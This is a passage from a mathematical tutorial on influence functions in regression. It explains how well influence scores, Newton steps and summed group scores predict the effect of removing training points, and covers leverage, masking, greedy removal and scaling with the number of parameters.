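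$$\hat\theta=\log\frac{m}{n-m}.$$

Removing a positive point replaces $m$ with $m-1$ and leaves the number of negatives unchanged. The exact removal effect is

$$\log\frac{m-1}{n-m}-\log\frac{m}{n-m}=\log\left(1-\frac1m\right).$$

The gradient of a positive point's loss is $-(n-m)/n$, and the Hessian is $n\cdot\frac mn\cdot\frac{n-m}{n}=m(n-m)/n$. The score is the gradient divided by the Hessian, which is $-1/m$.

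Every point has leverage $1/n$, so with 100 points the Newton step makes each score only about 1% larger:

| Positives among 100 points | Influence score | Newton step | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.0200 | −0.0202 | −0.0202 |
| 10 | −0.100 | −0.101 | −0.105 |
| 2 | −0.500 | −0.505 | −0.693 |
| 1 | −1.000 | −1.010 | −∞ |

The Newton step corrects almost the whole error when half the labels are positive, but very little of it when positives are rare. With ten positives, the curvature is 9 at the full fit and falls to 8.18 after we remove one of them and refit. The Newton step includes only 0.09 of that fall, which is the removed point's own contribution. The rest comes from the fitted probability falling from 10% to 9.1%, which makes $p(1-p)$ smaller. At a probability of one half, $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum, so it hardly changes when the fit moves slightly.

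The score for removing a negative point is $1/(n-m)$. With ten positives among 100 points, that is 0.011, so a positive point is about nine times as influential as a negative one. All the inputs are identical, so this difference comes entirely from the residuals, which are 0.9 for a positive and $-0.1$ for a negative.

The fitted probability is the mean of the labels, so for the probability this example is the same as the sample mean. Removing the only positive lowers the probability from 1% to 0, and the score for the probability predicts a fall of 0.99 percentage points. Dividing that by $1-1/n$ gives the exact fall of 1 point. The infinite error arises only in the log-odds, which fall without bound as the probability approaches zero.

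In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) give a general bound on the Newton step's error in models with a penalty on large parameters. The bound is proportional to how quickly the Hessian can change as the parameters move, so it is zero for a quadratic loss. It is also inversely proportional to the cube of the smallest curvature, including the penalty's contribution. In university lecture notes, Breheny makes the same point in practical terms, writing that one-step approximations are usually good but can be far from the true value for a very influential point.

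### Separable data

The infinite removal effect in the table occurs because the removal leaves only negative points. The loss then keeps falling as the log-odds decrease, so no finite value minimises it.

The same thing happens with several inputs if the data are separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the inputs is above a threshold for every positive example and below it for every negative one. Scaling up those weights and the threshold together makes the model more certain of every correct label, so the loss falls towards zero without reaching it. The model therefore has no finite best fit, and the curvature shrinks towards zero as the weights grow, so the parameters we get depend on when the optimiser stops.

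A score computed at the full fit doesn't show whether removing a point will make the data separable. Separation can occur within a small part of a large dataset. Suppose the only inputs in the hospital data mark a patient as a child or an adult, and three of the four children returned to hospital. Each child has a leverage of 1/4, however many adults there are. Removing one of the three who returned changes the log-odds for children by $-0.405$, compared with a score of $-0.333$ and a Newton step of $-0.444$, which overshoots. Removing the child who didn't return sends the log-odds for children to infinity, because all the remaining children returned, but the score for that removal is 1 and the Newton step is 1.33.

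The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the summed loss and so discourages large parameters. It adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which makes the loss strongly convex and guarantees one finite minimum. Here is what it does to the removal of a single positive among 100 points:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Fitted probability | Influence score | Removal effect |
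|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | −1.00 | −∞ |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | −0.95 | −2.67 |
| 1 | 4.1% | −0.193 | −0.210 |

With a weak penalty, the removal effect is finite, but the score is still only about a third of it. With a strong penalty, the score is within 8% of the effect, partly because no point can move the parameters very far. But the strong penalty also makes the model fit the training data less well, and it now predicts positives four times as often as they occur.

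With the penalty, the scores also no longer have to sum to zero. At the minimum, the training points' gradients cancel the penalty's gradient, $\lambda\hat\theta$, so they add up to $-\lambda\hat\theta$.

Logistic regression needs some penalty when it has at least as many parameters as training points, because the data are then almost always separable. Rubinstein and Hopkins used a model with 2,048 parameters and 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, and found that influence scores were accurate only under a strong penalty.

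### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang tested the scores on a ten-class logistic regression for handwritten digits. The model had 7,840 parameters and an L2 penalty, and they trained it on 55,000 MNIST images. They picked a misclassified test image and computed every training image's score for the loss on it. They then removed the 500 training images with the largest scores in either direction, one at a time, retraining the model after each removal and measuring how the loss on the test image changed.

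The predicted and actual changes matched closely, and Koh and Liang say the result also held for other test images. They don't give a correlation for this experiment. They got accurate results even when they estimated the inverse Hessian's effect from random samples of the training data instead of computing it in full.

Choosing the 500 highest-scoring images tests the scores where they predict the largest effects, but it can't reveal an image whose removal would matter a lot and whose score is too small to make the list. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) instead removed 20 random training points, one at a time, from logistic regressions with an L2 penalty on a cancer dataset and a diabetes dataset. They split the gap between the scores and the results of retraining into five sources, including the straight-line approximation,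 and found that all five were small. A random sample of 20 avoids selecting points by their scores, but is unlikely to include a rare outlier with high leverage. The two experiments support using scores for ordinary points in penalised models and for points with high scores, but they didn't test for the failures that occur in the small examples.

The match also depends on a smooth loss. Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine on the 1s and 7s. Its hinge loss falls in a straight line until a point is safely on the correct side of the boundary, then stays at zero. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist, so the Hessian contains no information about how close a point is to the corner. The scores considerably overestimated the effects of removal. When Koh and Liang kept the same fitted model but computed the scores with a slightly rounded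 hinge, the correlation with retraining was 0.95 for the 100 most influential images.

### Outliers at the top of every list

Even an accurate score may be a poor explanation of a prediction. A training point's residual is a factor in its score for every query, so a point that the model gets badly wrong tends to have a large score for all of them. The inverse Hessian can make these scores even larger. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) explains that an outlier's gradient may point in a direction where the loss has little curvature. Removing the outlier then moves the parameters a long way, which affects the predictions for many unrelated queries.

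An example's influence on its own loss is useful for finding errors in the data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the training emails in a spam dataset and ranked every email by this influence, which in logistic regression is $e_i^2\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i$. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. The ranking depends on both how badly the model fits an email and the email's position among the inputs.

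Influence is less useful for explaining a particular prediction when the same few high-loss training points dominate many predictions. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) illustrate this in *RelatIF* with a linear classifier on two inputs. A single outlier is the most influential training point for every query in a large region, and five other high-loss points cover all the remaining queries. They also trained a logistic regression on MNIST and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images, which yielded only 2,704 different images. The model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.168, so it misclassified most of them.

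Their alternative, RelatIF, ranks a training point by its effect on the query relative to its total effect on the model. They allow each point's weight to change by as much as it takes to move the parameters a fixed small distance, and ask which point would then change the query's loss the most. The answer is the point with the largest value, ignoring sign, of

$$\frac{\text{influence score on the query's loss}}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}.$$

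The denominator is the length of the parameter change that the score predicts. After dividing by it, only the direction of the change matters, so RelatIF amounts to a cosine similarity between that change and the query's gradient. A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss instead of the distance the parameters move, and divides by the square root of the point's influence on its own loss.

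In logistic regression with two classes, the size of a training point's residual doesn't affect its ranking under either version of RelatIF. That size multiplies both the score and the denominator, so it cancels and only the residual's sign remains. The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ would cancel in the same way, so replacing the scores with Newton steps would make no difference. In the one-parameter model, every point has a relative influence of the same size. The positive that was nine times as influential as a negative now differs from it only in sign. RelatIF therefore doesn't estimate the effect of removing a point, and it can rank first a point whose removal would change almost nothing.

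On MNIST, the first version of RelatIF chose 8,582 different images for the 10,000 queries, and the model gave them an average probability of 0.929. Barshan and colleagues then took 100 random test images, removed the top training image for each according to each method, and retrained. These are the average changes:

| Method for choosing the image | Change in loss on the query | Distance moved by the parameters |
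|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| RelatIF, first version | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

The images chosen by RelatIF had about four-fifths of the effect on the query while moving the parameters only a tenth as far. The standard errors for the first two effects on the query are 0.0023 and 0.0027, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that RelatIF's images have a smaller effect. Its advantage over the nearest neighbour is uncertain for the same reason.

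Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) have since used a similar normalisation for language models to stop training examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the scores.

The examples RelatIF selects look more like the query. On MNIST, they overlap with the query's nearest neighbours by 26% to 35%, compared with less than 3% for examples selected by influence scores. Whether that makes them better explanations depends on the reader. Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone whose dataset contains bad examples may want to see both sets, and they leave it to a future user study to test which one users find more helpful.

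## Do the influences of several points add up?

The influence score of a group of training points is the sum of its members' scores, because the score is linear in the gradient of the loss and a group's gradient is the sum of its members' gradients. The effect of removing the group is not the sum of the effects of removing each member alone, and the difference can be large even in a regression with one input.

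Take the five points from the linear regression example and enter the outlier $(6,0)$ twice, as might happen if someone saved the same record two times. The fitted line is now

$$\hat y=-1.25+0.25\,x.$$

Each copy of the outlier has a residual of $-0.25$ and a score of 0.0156 for the slope, so the two scores add up to 0.031. Removing one copy takes us back to the five-point fit and raises the slope from 0.25 to 0.28. The exact effect of removing one copy is therefore 0.03, and twice that is 0.06. But removing both copies leaves four points on the line $y=x$, so the slope rises from 0.25 to 1, a change of 0.75. That is 24 times the sum of the scores and 12.5 times the sum of the exact single effects.

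As long as one copy remains, it holds the line in place almost as firmly as two did. Adding a third copy makes the mismatch worse:

| Copies of (6,0) | Leverage of each | Sum of scores | Sum of single removal effects | Effect of removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.058 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.031 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.76 |

The leverage correction was exact for one outlier but hardly helps with two or three copies of it. Each copy now has moderate leverage, and an analyst who checked the points one at a time would see nothing alarming.

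### The exact effect of removing a group

Least squares has an exact formula for groups as well. Let $S$ be the group, let $X_S$ hold the input vectors of its members as rows, and let $e_S$ hold their residuals. Hu and colleagues derive the change in the parameters from the same kind of matrix identity as for a single point:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta=-H^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I-M_S)^{-1}e_S,\qquad M_S=X_SH^{-1}X_S^\top.$$

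The diagonal of $M_S$ holds the members' leverages. The other entries are the cross-leverages, $h_{ij}=\mathbf{x}_i^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_j$. If we raised the target of point $j$ by 1 and refitted, the fitted value at point $i$ would change by $h_{ij}$.

The vector $(I-M_S)^{-1}e_S$ contains the residuals that the group's members would have if we fitted the model without any of them. Replacing the inverse with the identity matrix gives the sum of the influence scores, which uses the residuals from the full fit. Keeping only the diagonal of $M_S$ gives the sum of the exact single effects, which corrects each residual for the point's own pull on the line but not for the other members' pull.

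For two points, the residual of point $i$ in the fit without either of them is

$$\frac{(1-h_j)\,e_i+h_{ij}\,e_j}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

The two points interact through their cross-leverage. It multiplies the other point's residual in the numerator, and its square makes the denominator smaller, which makes the whole expression larger. When the cross-leverage is zero, the formula reduces to $e_i/(1-h_i)$ and the effects of removing the two points add up exactly.

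The two copies of $(6,0)$ have the same input, so their cross-leverage equals their leverage, 0.479. The numerator is $-0.25$ and the denominator is 0.0417, so the residual is $-6$, which matches the error of the line $y=x$ at $x=6$. Correcting for only one copy gives a residual of $-0.48$.

In a model with an intercept, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the observed responses, with weights that add up to 1. A point with leverage below 1 must therefore have a non-zero cross-leverage with some other point, so the effects of some pairs always interact. In a large dataset most cross-leverages are tiny, so for small groups of ordinary points, adding their individual effects is a good approximation.

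### Amplification and masking

Hu and colleagues call it amplification when the effect of removing a group is much larger than the sum of its members' single effects. For $c$ identical copies of a point with leverage $h$, they show that

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all }c\text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}.$$

With two copies and a leverage of 0.479, the ratio is 25, and 25 times 0.03 is the 0.75 found by refitting. The ratio always exceeds $c$, and it grows without limit as the combined leverage $ch$ approaches 1. This can happen even when no single point has high leverage. Ten nearly identical points, each with a leverage of 0.096, have a combined leverage of 0.96, and removing them all has about 220 times the effect of removing one.

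Statisticians who look for outliers have long known this problem as masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another. Huang and colleagues prove a simple version for a line through the origin. Two points share an input $\lambda$, and their targets are $\lambda$ and $\lambda+c$. As $\lambda$ grows, the sum of the exact changes in slope from removing each point alone tends to zero. The size of the change from removing both tends to the distance between 1 and the slope fitted to the remaining points, and this distance can be arbitrarily large.

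Masking can make a ranking by exact single effects pick the wrong group. Hu and colleagues prove this in the setting of their earlier theorem, where two points A and B lie off a plane that contains all the others, but now A and B each have $c$ copies and A has the higher leverage. By their Theorem 3.5, one can always choose B's distance from the plane, and a matching query, so that the ranking misses the most influential group of size $c$. It ranks the copies of B above those of A, although removing the copies of A moves the prediction further.

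Suppose the data contain two copies each of A and B, and each copy has leverage 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Removing both copies of A has 6 times the effect of removing one, while for B the factor is 2.25. Ranking by single effects therefore puts the pairs in the wrong order whenever B's single effect is larger than A's but less than 2.7 times as large.

### Cancellation

The effect of removing a group can also be smaller than the effect of removing just one of its members. In the earlier example of five points with a single outlier, moving $(-1,-1)$ up to $(-1,0)$ gives a fitted slope of 0.26. Removing $(6,0)$ then raises the slope by 0.84, and removing $(-1,0)$ raises it by 0.032. No other single removal raises it. Someone looking for the pair whose removal would raise the slope most would naturally pick these two points, but removing both raises it by only 0.74.

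The effect of the second removal has changed sign. While the outlier is present, $(-1,0)$ lies to the left of the mean input and well above the line, so it pulls the slope down. Removing the outlier moves the mean input from 0 to $-1.5$. The point $(-1,0)$ is now to the right of the mean and still above the line, so it pulls the slope up, and removing it lowers the slope by 0.1.

The best pair to remove is $(6,0)$ and $(0,0)$, whose removal raises the slope by 1.24. Removing $(0,0)$ alone does not change the slope, because the point sits exactly at the mean input. Once the outlier $(6,0)$ is gone, $(0,0)$ is the point furthest to the right, and removing it raises the slope by a further 0.4. Single-point effects computed on the full dataset cannot show this, even if they are exact.

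Hu and colleagues call this pattern cancellation. Their Theorem 3.6 states that whenever A and B have a non-zero cross-leverage, B's distance and a matching query can be chosen so that ranking by exact single effects picks the wrong pair. (B may have to lie on the opposite side of the plane from A.) In their construction, A and B have the two largest positive single effects, yet removing both changes the prediction less than removing one of them.

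As with their first theorem, they chose the targets and the query to produce the failure, so the result does not show how often the failure matters for groups of points that arise in practice.

### How summed scores do on ordinary groups

Koh and colleagues tested this on logistic regressions with an L2 penalty. They used five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 training points each: the hospital readmissions, spam emails, pictures of dogs and fish, MNIST digits, and sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points, and retrained the model without each group.

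They wanted to make the scores fail, so they mostly chose groups whose members resembled each other. Some groups had similar values of a feature, and others came from clusters of similar inputs or similar gradients. They also drew groups from the points with the most positive or most negative scores for a query, and added random groups for comparison. They measured the prediction and loss on a query, and the loss on the removed points.

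The summed scores ranked the groups very well, with a Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects, which compares only their rankings, of 0.89 to 0.99 across the datasets and behaviours. But the sums nearly always understated the effects, sometimes by a lot. The exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on the query. For these, the curvature of that loss adds a second error, as it did for the sample mean.

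Some of the agreement could come from group size, since the groups differed by a factor of 100 and larger groups tend to have larger effects. When Koh and colleagues chose groups by score, they partly guarded against this by including some small groups with high average scores and some with lower ones.

They explain the understatement with the Newton step, which leaves the whole removed group out of the Hessian. On the four datasets where they computed it, the Newton step was close to the result of retraining, with the largest errors on the hospital data. Most of the summed score's error therefore came from keeping the removed points' curvature in the Hessian.

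This error need not change the ranking of groups. If we remove a random fraction $\alpha$ of a large dataset and the penalty is weak, the Hessian shrinks by about the same fraction in every direction, so the Newton step is roughly the summed score divided by $1-\alpha$. When we remove a quarter of the data, the summed score is about a quarter too small. This is true of every random group of that size, so their order doesn't change.

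The ranking may be wrong when a group supplies most of the curvature in some direction. The two copies of $(6,0)$ are an extreme case, since they account for 96% of the leverage at their own input. For $c$ copies of one point in logistic regression, Koh and colleagues show that the Newton step is the summed score divided by $1-ch$, where $h$ is the weighted leverage. The summed score therefore always understates the Newton step in this case, by a factor that can differ between groups.

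Koh and colleagues used this to build two counterexamples. In the first, all the training points lie on two perpendicular axes, and every group consists of copies of a single point. They placed the points so that the correction factor grows quickly along one axis and slowly along the other, so a group with a low summed score can have a large Newton step.

In the second, they drew 120 points from two overlapping clouds in 60 dimensions. Removing certain pairs changes the direction of the Newton step as well as its length. They picked the 120 pairs with the largest changes in direction, then solved for a query on which the summed scores and the Newton steps were nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the two had opposite signs. Producing this result required a deliberate search over both pairs and queries.

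Their theory allows much larger errors than they saw in the real datasets. A stronger penalty narrows the range of possible errors, and the correlations did rise with the penalty, but the penalties in the main experiments were too weak to explain the agreement. Koh and colleagues leave open why the errors on real data were so small.

The agreement also held for groups that already existed in the data. One dataset contains 392,702 pairs of sentences written with the help of 380 crowdworkers. The model has to decide whether the second sentence agrees with the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Koh and colleagues summed the scores of each worker's examples and compared the sums with the effect of retraining without those examples. The rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The most prolific worker contributed 35,000 examples, and retraining without them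 made the model's overall test performance worse.

Summed scores are therefore useful for ranking groups chosen for other reasons, such as the contributions of different workers or hospitals. The ranking is more reliable than the sums themselves, which usually underestimate the groups' effects. Finding the group with the largest effect is harder, because there are an enormous number of groups to search and a group whose members mask each other may have a summed score close to zero.

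### Searching for the most influential group

One reason to look for the worst group is to check whether a conclusion depends on a handful of observations. Trying every group is impractical. With 400 observations and an analysis that takes one second, checking every group of four would take over 33 years.

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) proposed using summed scores instead. The group of $k$ points with the largest sum is then the $k$ points with the largest scores, so finding it takes only one fit and a sort.

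They applied this to a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Regressing household business profit on an intercept and a treatment indicator gave an estimated effect of $-4.55$ dollars every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power. The standard error was 5.88, so the estimate wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. One household had a score of 4.95. Refitting without it changed the estimate to 0.4, as predicted from its score. Without 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, the estimate was 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant benefit.

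Summed scores are accurate for this regression because its leverages are small. A household's leverage is one divided by the number of households in its arm of the trial, and households in different arms have a cross-leverage of zero. If the arms are about equal in size, the exact effect of removing 15 households from one arm is about 0.2% larger than the sum of their scores.

Extreme profits caused much of the fragility. A common estimate of the standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. By that estimate, a single household, with a score of 4.95, accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error. The reported standard error fell from 5.88 to 3.19 when Broderick and colleagues removed that household, which is consistent with this estimate.

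Removing a small share of the data can change a result even when there are no outliers. Broderick and colleagues show that if the influence scores follow a normal distribution, removing the 1% of points that push the estimate furthest in one direction shifts it by about $0.0266\sqrt n$ standard errors. With 10,000 points this is 2.7 standard errors, enough to reverse the sign of a result that just reaches statistical significance. The shift, measured in standard errors, grows with the dataset because standard errors shrink and the effect of dropping a fixed share of the data does not. Some of the economic results they examined withstood the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data, while others changed sign or lost significance when less than 1% was removed.

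We can check the approximation by refitting the model once without the suggested group. If the conclusion changes, this proves that dropping a group can change it, however rough the scores were. If the conclusion doesn't change, dropping a different group might still change it.

### Fragility that the sums miss

Huang and colleagues looked for such missed groups in linear regressions where removing at most 1% of the data reverses the sign of a slope. Their first construction was the single extreme point described earlier. Ranking points by the exact effect of removing each one solves that case, so they built two more in which reversing the sign requires removing a group of points.

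The first of these is a distant clump. A thousand points with inputs near 0 scatter around a line with slope $-1$, and ten more points have inputs near 25 and targets near 15. The trend within each group is downwards, but the line fitted to all the points slopes upwards because it has to pass near both groups. If the ten points coincided, each would have a leverage of about 0.096, as in the earlier calculation. The points with the highest scores were a mixture of clump points and ordinary ones, and so were the points with the highest single effects.

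The other construction has a poorly conditioned bulk, meaning that the inputs of the 1,000 ordinary points hardly vary (their standard deviation is about 0.03) while their targets vary a lot. The bulk therefore barely constrains the slope, and ten points with inputs near $-1$ mostly determine it. The reversal is less striking here than it looks, because the new estimate of $-1.04$, made without the ten points, has a standard error of about 1 and is compatible with zero.

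This table shows which methods found a group that reverses the sign, in these constructions and in three real datasets. The last column refers to removing the point with the largest exact effect, refitting, and repeating:

| Data | Slope with all points | Slope without the group | Highest scores | Highest single effects | Refit after each removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme point | about 1 | about −1 | missed | found | found |
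| Distant clump of 10 | 0.52 | −0.99 | missed | missed | found |
| Poorly conditioned bulk, 10 other points | 7.40 | −1.04 | missed | missed | found |
| Gene activity in mouse cells, 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 | −0.003 | missed | missed | found |
| House price against pool area, 3 of 340 | 207.78 | −6.66 | missed | missed | found |
| Sparrows, one bird | −0.69 | 0.399 | found | found | found |

In the gene data, 99.5% of the inputs are zero, so the few cells with nonzero values determine the slope. The sums failed even though Huang and colleagues allowed 656 cells to be removed, almost four times as many as necessary. They thinned the house-price data so that three houses would make up about 1% of it. They note that the points responsible for these failures have very high leverage.

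More elaborate methods did not do better overall. Huang and colleagues tried two optimisation-based methods that other researchers had designed for this problem. One missed the sparrow. The other missed the sparrow and the mouse cells even in its better configuration, and without a good starting point it also missed all three constructions.

### Removing one point at a time

Refitting after each removal works because it measures every point's effect in the current dataset, so it accounts for interactions with the points already removed. With two copies of $(6,0)$, the first step removes one copy, since its effect of 0.03 is the largest increase. After refitting, the other copy has an effect of 0.72. The same procedure works in the cancellation example, where $(0,0)$ becomes influential only after the outlier is removed.

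A greedy procedure takes the best immediate step each time. Greedy removal needs accurate effects at each step, and if it used influence scores instead, it would still miss the single extreme point. Greedy removal with exact effects was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues also found that updating the ranking after each removal worked better than ranking the points once, for every group size they tried, in a linear regression of concrete strength and a logistic regression on simulated waveforms.

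The greedy method needs roughly one round of calculation for every point removed. With 75,000 points and 50 parameters, it took Huang and colleagues 76 seconds, about 1,500 times as long as ranking the exact effects once. One of the optimisation methods took an hour. The greedy method is practical for linear regression, where a simple formula gives the effect of each removal. But for a model that takes a day to train, removing 100 points this way would take more than three months of refitting.

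Greedy removal can also go wrong at the first step. Hu and colleagues prove that it finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if the most influential single point belongs to that pair. Otherwise, it first removes a point outside that pair and never puts it back. This happens in the setting of Theorem 3.5, where B has a larger effect on its own than a single copy of A, but the copies of A form the most influential group.

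Three copies of $(6,0)$ are enough to produce this failure. The slope of the full fit is 0.239. Removing one copy raises it by 0.011, while removing $(0,0)$ raises it by 0.026, so the greedy method removes $(0,0)$ first. It then removes $(-1,-1)$ and $(-2,-2)$, which brings the slope to 0.333. Removing the three copies instead would have raised it to 1.

That example removes three points out of seven, far more than the 1% that Huang and colleagues had in mind. Like others before them, they made the greedy method fail on carefully arranged data, but they found no realistic dataset on which the version with exact effects failed. At every step, some member of their clump of ten had the largest effect, so the method never removed a wrong point. The members of a larger or tighter clump could be harder to find.

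Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible total when every addition helps and each one helps less as the group grows. This guarantee doesn't hold in general for removing points, because each removal can have a larger effect as the group grows. In the six-point example, removing the second copy changes the slope 24 times as much as removing the first.

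## How does accuracy depend on the number of parameters?

Most of the failures so far came from a few points with unusually high leverage. When a model has many parameters, ordinary points have high leverage too, so the score understates the effect of removing almost any of them.

Write $d$ for the number of parameters and $n$ for the number of training points. In least squares, the leverages are the diagonal entries of $XH^{-1}X^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the input vectors and $H=X^\top X$. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its trace, and the trace of a product stays the same when we move the last factor to the front. So

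$$\sum_i h_i=\operatorname{tr}(XH^{-1}X^\top)=\operatorname{tr}(X^\top XH^{-1})=\operatorname{tr}(I_d)=d.$$

The average leverage is therefore $d/n$, whatever the inputs are. For a point with average leverage, the removal effect is $1/(1-d/n)$ times the score:

| Parameters per training point, $d/n$ | Removal effect divided by score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

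With 50 parameters, the score of such a point is 1% too small if there are 5,000 training points and 50% too small if there are 100.

An error that scales every score equally doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution, with 1,000 points and 500 parameters. The leverages have a standard deviation of 0.022 around their average of 0.5, so the correction factor lies between about 1.8 and 2.2 for 95% of the points. Every score is about half the size it should be, but the ranking is mostly right. The ranking suffers when leverages vary a lot between points, and we can't tell from $d/n$ whether they do.

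An L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ lowers the total leverage. If the unpenalised loss has curvatures $s_1,\dots,s_d$ along its principal directions, the leverages add up to

$$\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}.$$

A direction in parameter space counts as half a parameter if the data and the penalty contribute equal curvature along it, and as a tenth of a parameter if the data contribute a ninth as much as the penalty. A model with more parameters than training points can therefore still have low leverages if the penalty is strong enough.

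### Close to a perfect fit

When $d=n$ and the inputs are linearly independent, least squares fits every training point exactly. Every residual is 0 and every leverage is 1, so all the scores are 0 and the exact removal formula gives 0/0. The formula fails because the remaining $n-1$ points can't determine $n$ parameters, so there is no unique refit. For example, if we fit a line to two points and remove one, any line through the other fits perfectly.

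A small penalty makes the refit unique, but the influence score can then be close to zero even when removing the point has a large effect. For example, if a model has one parameter $\theta$, one training point with target 1, and loss $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+\tfrac{0.01}{2}\theta^2$, the fitted value of $\theta$ is 0.990. Removing the point leaves only the penalty, so $\theta$ falls to 0, a change of $-0.990$. The score predicts a change of $-0.0098$, about 1% of the actual change. The point's leverage $h$ is 0.990, and dividing the predicted change by $1-h$ gives the exact effect.

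Scores can also rank points badly just before the limit. Here is a line fitted to three points, which leaves one more point than there are parameters:

| Training point | Residual | Residual from the fit without the point | Score for the slope | Removal effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.286 | 1.0 |
| (1, 0) | −1.5 | −2.33 | −0.107 | −0.167 |
| (3, 7) | 0.5 | 7.0 | −0.179 | −2.5 |

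The first point has the largest score, but removing the third changes the slope two and a half times as much. Leaving each point out of its own fit reverses the order of the residuals. This happens in every least-squares fit with one more point than parameters, because $1-h_i$ is then proportional to $e_i^2$. The leave-one-out residual, $e_i/(1-h_i)$, is therefore proportional to $1/e_i$, so the point with the smallest residual is the one that the other points predict worst.

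### Error rates in logistic regression

In logistic regression the curvature changes as well, so the leverages alone don't determine the error. Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out how the error grows with $n$, $d$ and the number of removed points $k$ in a toy model with independent standard normal inputs and no penalty. They assume that the length of the best parameter vector for the whole population doesn't grow or shrink with $n$, and that $k$ and $d$ are both far smaller than $\sqrt n$. The labels don't have to come from a logistic model.

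They measured the distance between parameter vectors, both on average over random groups of $k$ points and for the worst possible group. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the rates are:

| Distance | Random group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| From the Newton step to the true refit | $\dfrac{kd}{n^2}$ | $\dfrac{k^2+kd}{n^2}$ |
| From the Newton step to the summed scores | $\dfrac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}$ | $\dfrac{k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}$ |

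When the second distance is much larger than the first, it is approximately the error of the summed scores. This happens for both kinds of group when $d$ is much larger than $k$. For the worst group with $k$ larger than $d$, both distances are of order $k^2/n^2$, so the theorem no longer shows that the Newton step is more accurate.

The rates are easier to read as fractions of the effect itself. Removing $k$ random points moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$. Dividing by this gives a relative error of about

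$$\frac{k+d}{n}\ \text{ for the summed scores,}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{kd}}{n}\ \text{ for the Newton step.}$$

The error of the scores has two parts. One comes from the fraction of the data removed, $k/n$, and is the shortfall that Koh and colleagues saw when they removed large groups. The other comes from the number of parameters per point, $d/n$, which is the average leverage. This part remains even when we remove only one point.

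For one point out of a million, the relative error of the score is about 0.001% with 10 parameters and 0.01% with 100. The Newton step's error is about 0.0003% with 10 parameters and 0.001% with 100. These figures ignore the constants, so only their growth is meaningful. With ten times as many parameters, the score's relative error is ten times larger and the Newton step's is about three times larger.

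The assumptions force all these errors to be tiny, because $(k+d)/n$ is far below $1/\sqrt n$ when $k$ and $d$ are far below $\sqrt n$. The theorem shows how the error starts to grow but doesn't cover models where it is large. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups still hold when $k$ and $d$ are a fixed fraction of $n$. For the worst group, they expect an extra error of order $k^2d^{3/2}/n^3$, which arises when removing the points moves the parameters towards a single remaining point with a large input vector.

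Earlier guarantees, which assumed strong convexity across the whole range of parameters, were too loose to show this growth. Logistic regression meets that assumption only with a penalty, and the error bound is then proportional to $1/\lambda^3$, where $\lambda$ is now the penalty per training point. The penalty that predicts best is usually around $d/n$, which makes the bound roughly $k^2n/d^2$, so it gets worse with more data. For one point out of a million and 10 parameters, the bound is 10,000, while the model's whole parameter vector has a length of about 1.

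Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid this by looking only near the Newton step. They first bound the gradient that remains after the step, which depends on how much the Hessian changed along the way. They then use the curvature near the end of the step to turn this into a bound on the distance from the true minimum.

In the one-parameter model with 10 positives among 100 points, the Newton step for removing a positive changes the log-odds by $-0.1010$. After this step, the loss on the remaining points has gradient 0.0357 and curvature 8.21. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives an estimate that the minimum is another 0.0043 in the same direction, which agrees with the exact removal effect of $-0.1054$. This estimate doesn't require refitting the model.

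### Rescaling the scores in larger models

A Newton step requires a new inverse Hessian for every group. In an earlier paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed rescaled influence, an estimate that takes less computation because it adds up the Newton steps for removing each point alone. In linear and logistic regression, this only requires dividing each score by $1-h_i$ before adding. The result is still a sum over points, so sorting the points is enough to find the group with the largest estimated effect on a linear behaviour.

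They tested it on logistic regressions with a mild L2 penalty. The inputs were mostly the outputs of pretrained neural networks that they left unchanged, so the fitted part of each model was convex:

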